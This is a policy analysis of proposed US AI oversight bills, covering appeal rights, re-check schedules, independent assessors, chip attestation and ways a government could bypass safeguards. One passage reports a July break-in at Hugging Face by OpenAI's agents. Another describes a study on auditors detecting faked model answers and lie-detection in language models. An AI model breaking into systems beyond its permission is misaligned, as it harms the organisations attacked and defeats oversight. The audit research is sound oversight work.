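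Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to warn a developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The order would describe what created the risk and what would have to change for Commerce to lift the order. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce would have 30 days from that request to rule. At the hearing, Commerce would have to disclose the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order.

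When Commerce issued its June directive against Anthropic, its letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic. The bill would have required those details, so Anthropic would have received reasons quickly. Commerce would also have needed to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But Anthropic might not have had a ruling on its appeal before its models were back for everyone, which took 18 days. Commerce could have taken longer than that to rule, and courts could have reviewed a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

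The appeal also goes to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, although Commerce may appoint a hearing officer. Once Commerce made the order final, a developer could go to the federal trial court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies less protection. A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could then petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill requires a report to Congress on why the department acted, but doesn't require the department to give the company written reasons.

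Neither bill lets customers appeal. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could order a developer to suspend particular users after an incident, and under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could restrict use by particular people or categories of people. A hospital that lost access to a model this way would have to rely on the developer to challenge the decision. The Kill Switch Act does require the developer to notify affected users where practicable.

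A full court case would usually be too slow to help a company refused as a trusted partner, because the model would probably be on general release before a judge ruled. A written reason and a second opinion from another agency within two weeks would help most applicants more. This would take staff time and lead to some appeals from companies that officials were right to refuse.

### Expiry dates and re-checks

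Re-checks are the main remedy for drift. Suppose that 8% of the hosts on a list stop meeting its criteria each year. After three years, about 78% (0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92) would still qualify. The table shows the effect on a list of 200 hosts.

| Schedule | Unqualified just before a check | Unqualified on average | Checks each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three years | 22% (44 hosts) | 11.5% (23 hosts) | About 67 |
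| Every year | 8% (16 hosts) | About 4% (8 hosts) | 200 |

The 8% is invented. The calculation also assumes that hosts fail at a steady rate, that none qualifies again on its own, that every check is perfect, and that the list-keeper replaces each host it removes with a qualified one.

The least realistic of these assumptions is that checks are perfect. If each yearly check missed half of the unqualified hosts at random, some would stay on the list for several years, and about 11% of the list would be unqualified on average. Perfect checks every three years would give almost the same result with a third as many visits. A list-keeper with a fixed budget may therefore do better with fewer but more thorough inspections. It also has to get permission for them beforehand, which Commerce failed to do for its Validated End-User reviews in China.

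A list-keeper can also require a new check whenever something important changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would update their ownership disclosures each year, and sooner if ownership of a frontier model or other reported information changed. The outside assessors of the largest developers would report at least every six months. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the assessor would have seven days to tell the government. This improves on relying on a company to report facts that could make it lose its status.

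An expiry date on a restriction forces the government to justify continuing it. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a new finding every 90 days. But if permission expires, officials can use the renewal as leverage, as they could with the chipmakers' annual licences. A list-keeper could keep most of the benefit of an expiry date by renewing permission automatically unless an inspector records a specific failure.

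### More than one decision-maker

Requiring several bodies to agree makes it harder for one official to admit a friend or punish an enemy. It can also catch honest mistakes, because a second agency may know something the first doesn't. The Commerce Department's End-User Review Committee has worked this way for years.

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director a large role in setting the test for what counts as a covered frontier model, and the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider can catch errors. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors, while security agencies keep the final decision.

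These centres already have secure facilities and cyber experts. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the Pentagon rather than on money from AI companies. A centre would be well placed to tell the NSA that its test was technically flawed, but it would be less comfortable contradicting the Pentagon about a company that the Defense Secretary had publicly attacked. The proposal therefore protects better against technical mistakes and pressure from companies than against pressure from the government.

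The FRONTIER Act concentrates authority more. The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security and would have to consult them before acting, but could ignore their advice. This arrangement can be defended in an emergency, when waiting for four departments to agree could be dangerous, but that argument doesn't apply to routine decisions such as which power companies get early access.

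### Independent assessors

Accreditation lets a company prove its security to an outside expert and show the result to several list-keepers. FedRAMP, the US programme for authorising cloud services, has worked this way since 2011. A cloud company typically hires an accredited assessor to test its service against published controls. A federal agency then decides whether to authorise the service, and other agencies can reuse the evidence.

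GAO reported in 2019 that agencies' FedRAMP authorisations had risen from 390 to 926 in about two years. But 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed also used cloud services that had not been through the programme. Companies have long complained about the expense and about reviews that can take more than a year. Under the traditional route, a company also needed a federal agency to sponsor it, which is easier for a company that already has government customers. In 2025 the programme began testing a faster route that relies more on automated checks and doesn't require a sponsor.

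A year-long accreditation would be far too slow for trusted partners. Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos within six to twelve months, so a defender that began accreditation the day it heard about Mythos might finish after attackers had a similar tool. Accreditation would have to cover the organisation instead of a particular model, and happen before that model appeared.

Assessors can also become too friendly with the companies that pay them. The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to report their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry. Commerce would have to revoke an assessor's licence if it lost that independence or, in most cases, if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

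These rules would help, but assessors would have few potential clients. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. An assessor with three such clients could lose a third of its business by annoying one of them. The bill would have GAO report on the assessors' independence every year, which might reveal the problem but wouldn't give assessors more clients. A government could remove much of the pressure to please clients by assigning assessors to developers and paying them from a common fee.

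Registering auditors is a weaker measure. Under AB 1405, a bill California legislators proposed in 2025, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency and the public could report misconduct. A registry makes it easier to find out who did an audit and whether anyone has complained, but enrolment by itself is little evidence of competence.

Even a competent and honest auditor can't do much without access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

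The same paper tests how much access auditors need. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing it had. Seeing the inner layers was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Extra queries and computing mattered more than access to the inner layers when the auditor measured whether a model treated two groups differently.

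The result on faked answers matters most for trusted lists, because developers supply most of the evidence about themselves. However, the researchers got that result from 1,500 small models they built themselves, so it may not carry over to frontier models. In their lie-detection test on four large language models, a single inner layer gave most of the benefit. If that holds more widely, a developer could give auditors useful evidence without revealing everything about its model.

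### Checking what a data centre runs

Technical checks could reduce drift among hosts by replacing occasional visits with frequent measurements. They could also catch wrongful inclusion, since a host may not run its data centre as its paperwork describes.

Location is the easiest thing to check. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion can delay it. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine.

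Such a check would help against smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Location records could help investigators find out whether the company's chips had moved, but would not show whether somebody in China was renting a chip that had never left Singapore.

An inspector could learn what a chip is running through remote attestation, in which the chip signs a report on the software it has loaded. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already support this for customers who want to keep their data private from the cloud company. The inspector can compare the report with a list of approved software. This works well for a fixed program, but a customer can use the same approved software to train a medical model or a hacking model.

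The cloud company's own records don't fill that gap, because they don't show what data went into a model. An inspector also can't attest chips that the host has hidden. For now, a government would still need site visits and customer records, and could use the technical checks to decide where to send its inspectors. Closer monitoring of a host may also expose honest customers' trade secrets to whoever does the monitoring.

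### How a determined government could get around them

A president who wants to help or hurt a company can use a power that the safeguards don't cover. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official restricted a model for that reason in any other way, the developer could sue.

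Officials could give a reason other than catastrophic risk, though. The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, for example, and the Commerce Department could cite foreign access to technology. A developer would then have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and judicial review to apply whatever authority the government uses, which would close much of this gap.

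The Center also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has generally needed to pass a law to overturn an executive decision, and the president can veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If everyone voted, the incoming Democrats would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Informal requests are even harder to control. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to, and there was no order for a court to review. The FRONTIER Act covers "any action" that has the effect of limiting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer might be able to challenge a request too. But a developer that complies to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue. Congress could instead require officials to put every such request in writing and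 report it to a committee within a few days. That would not stop the pressure, but customers and rivals harmed by a request would no longer depend on the developer to reveal it.
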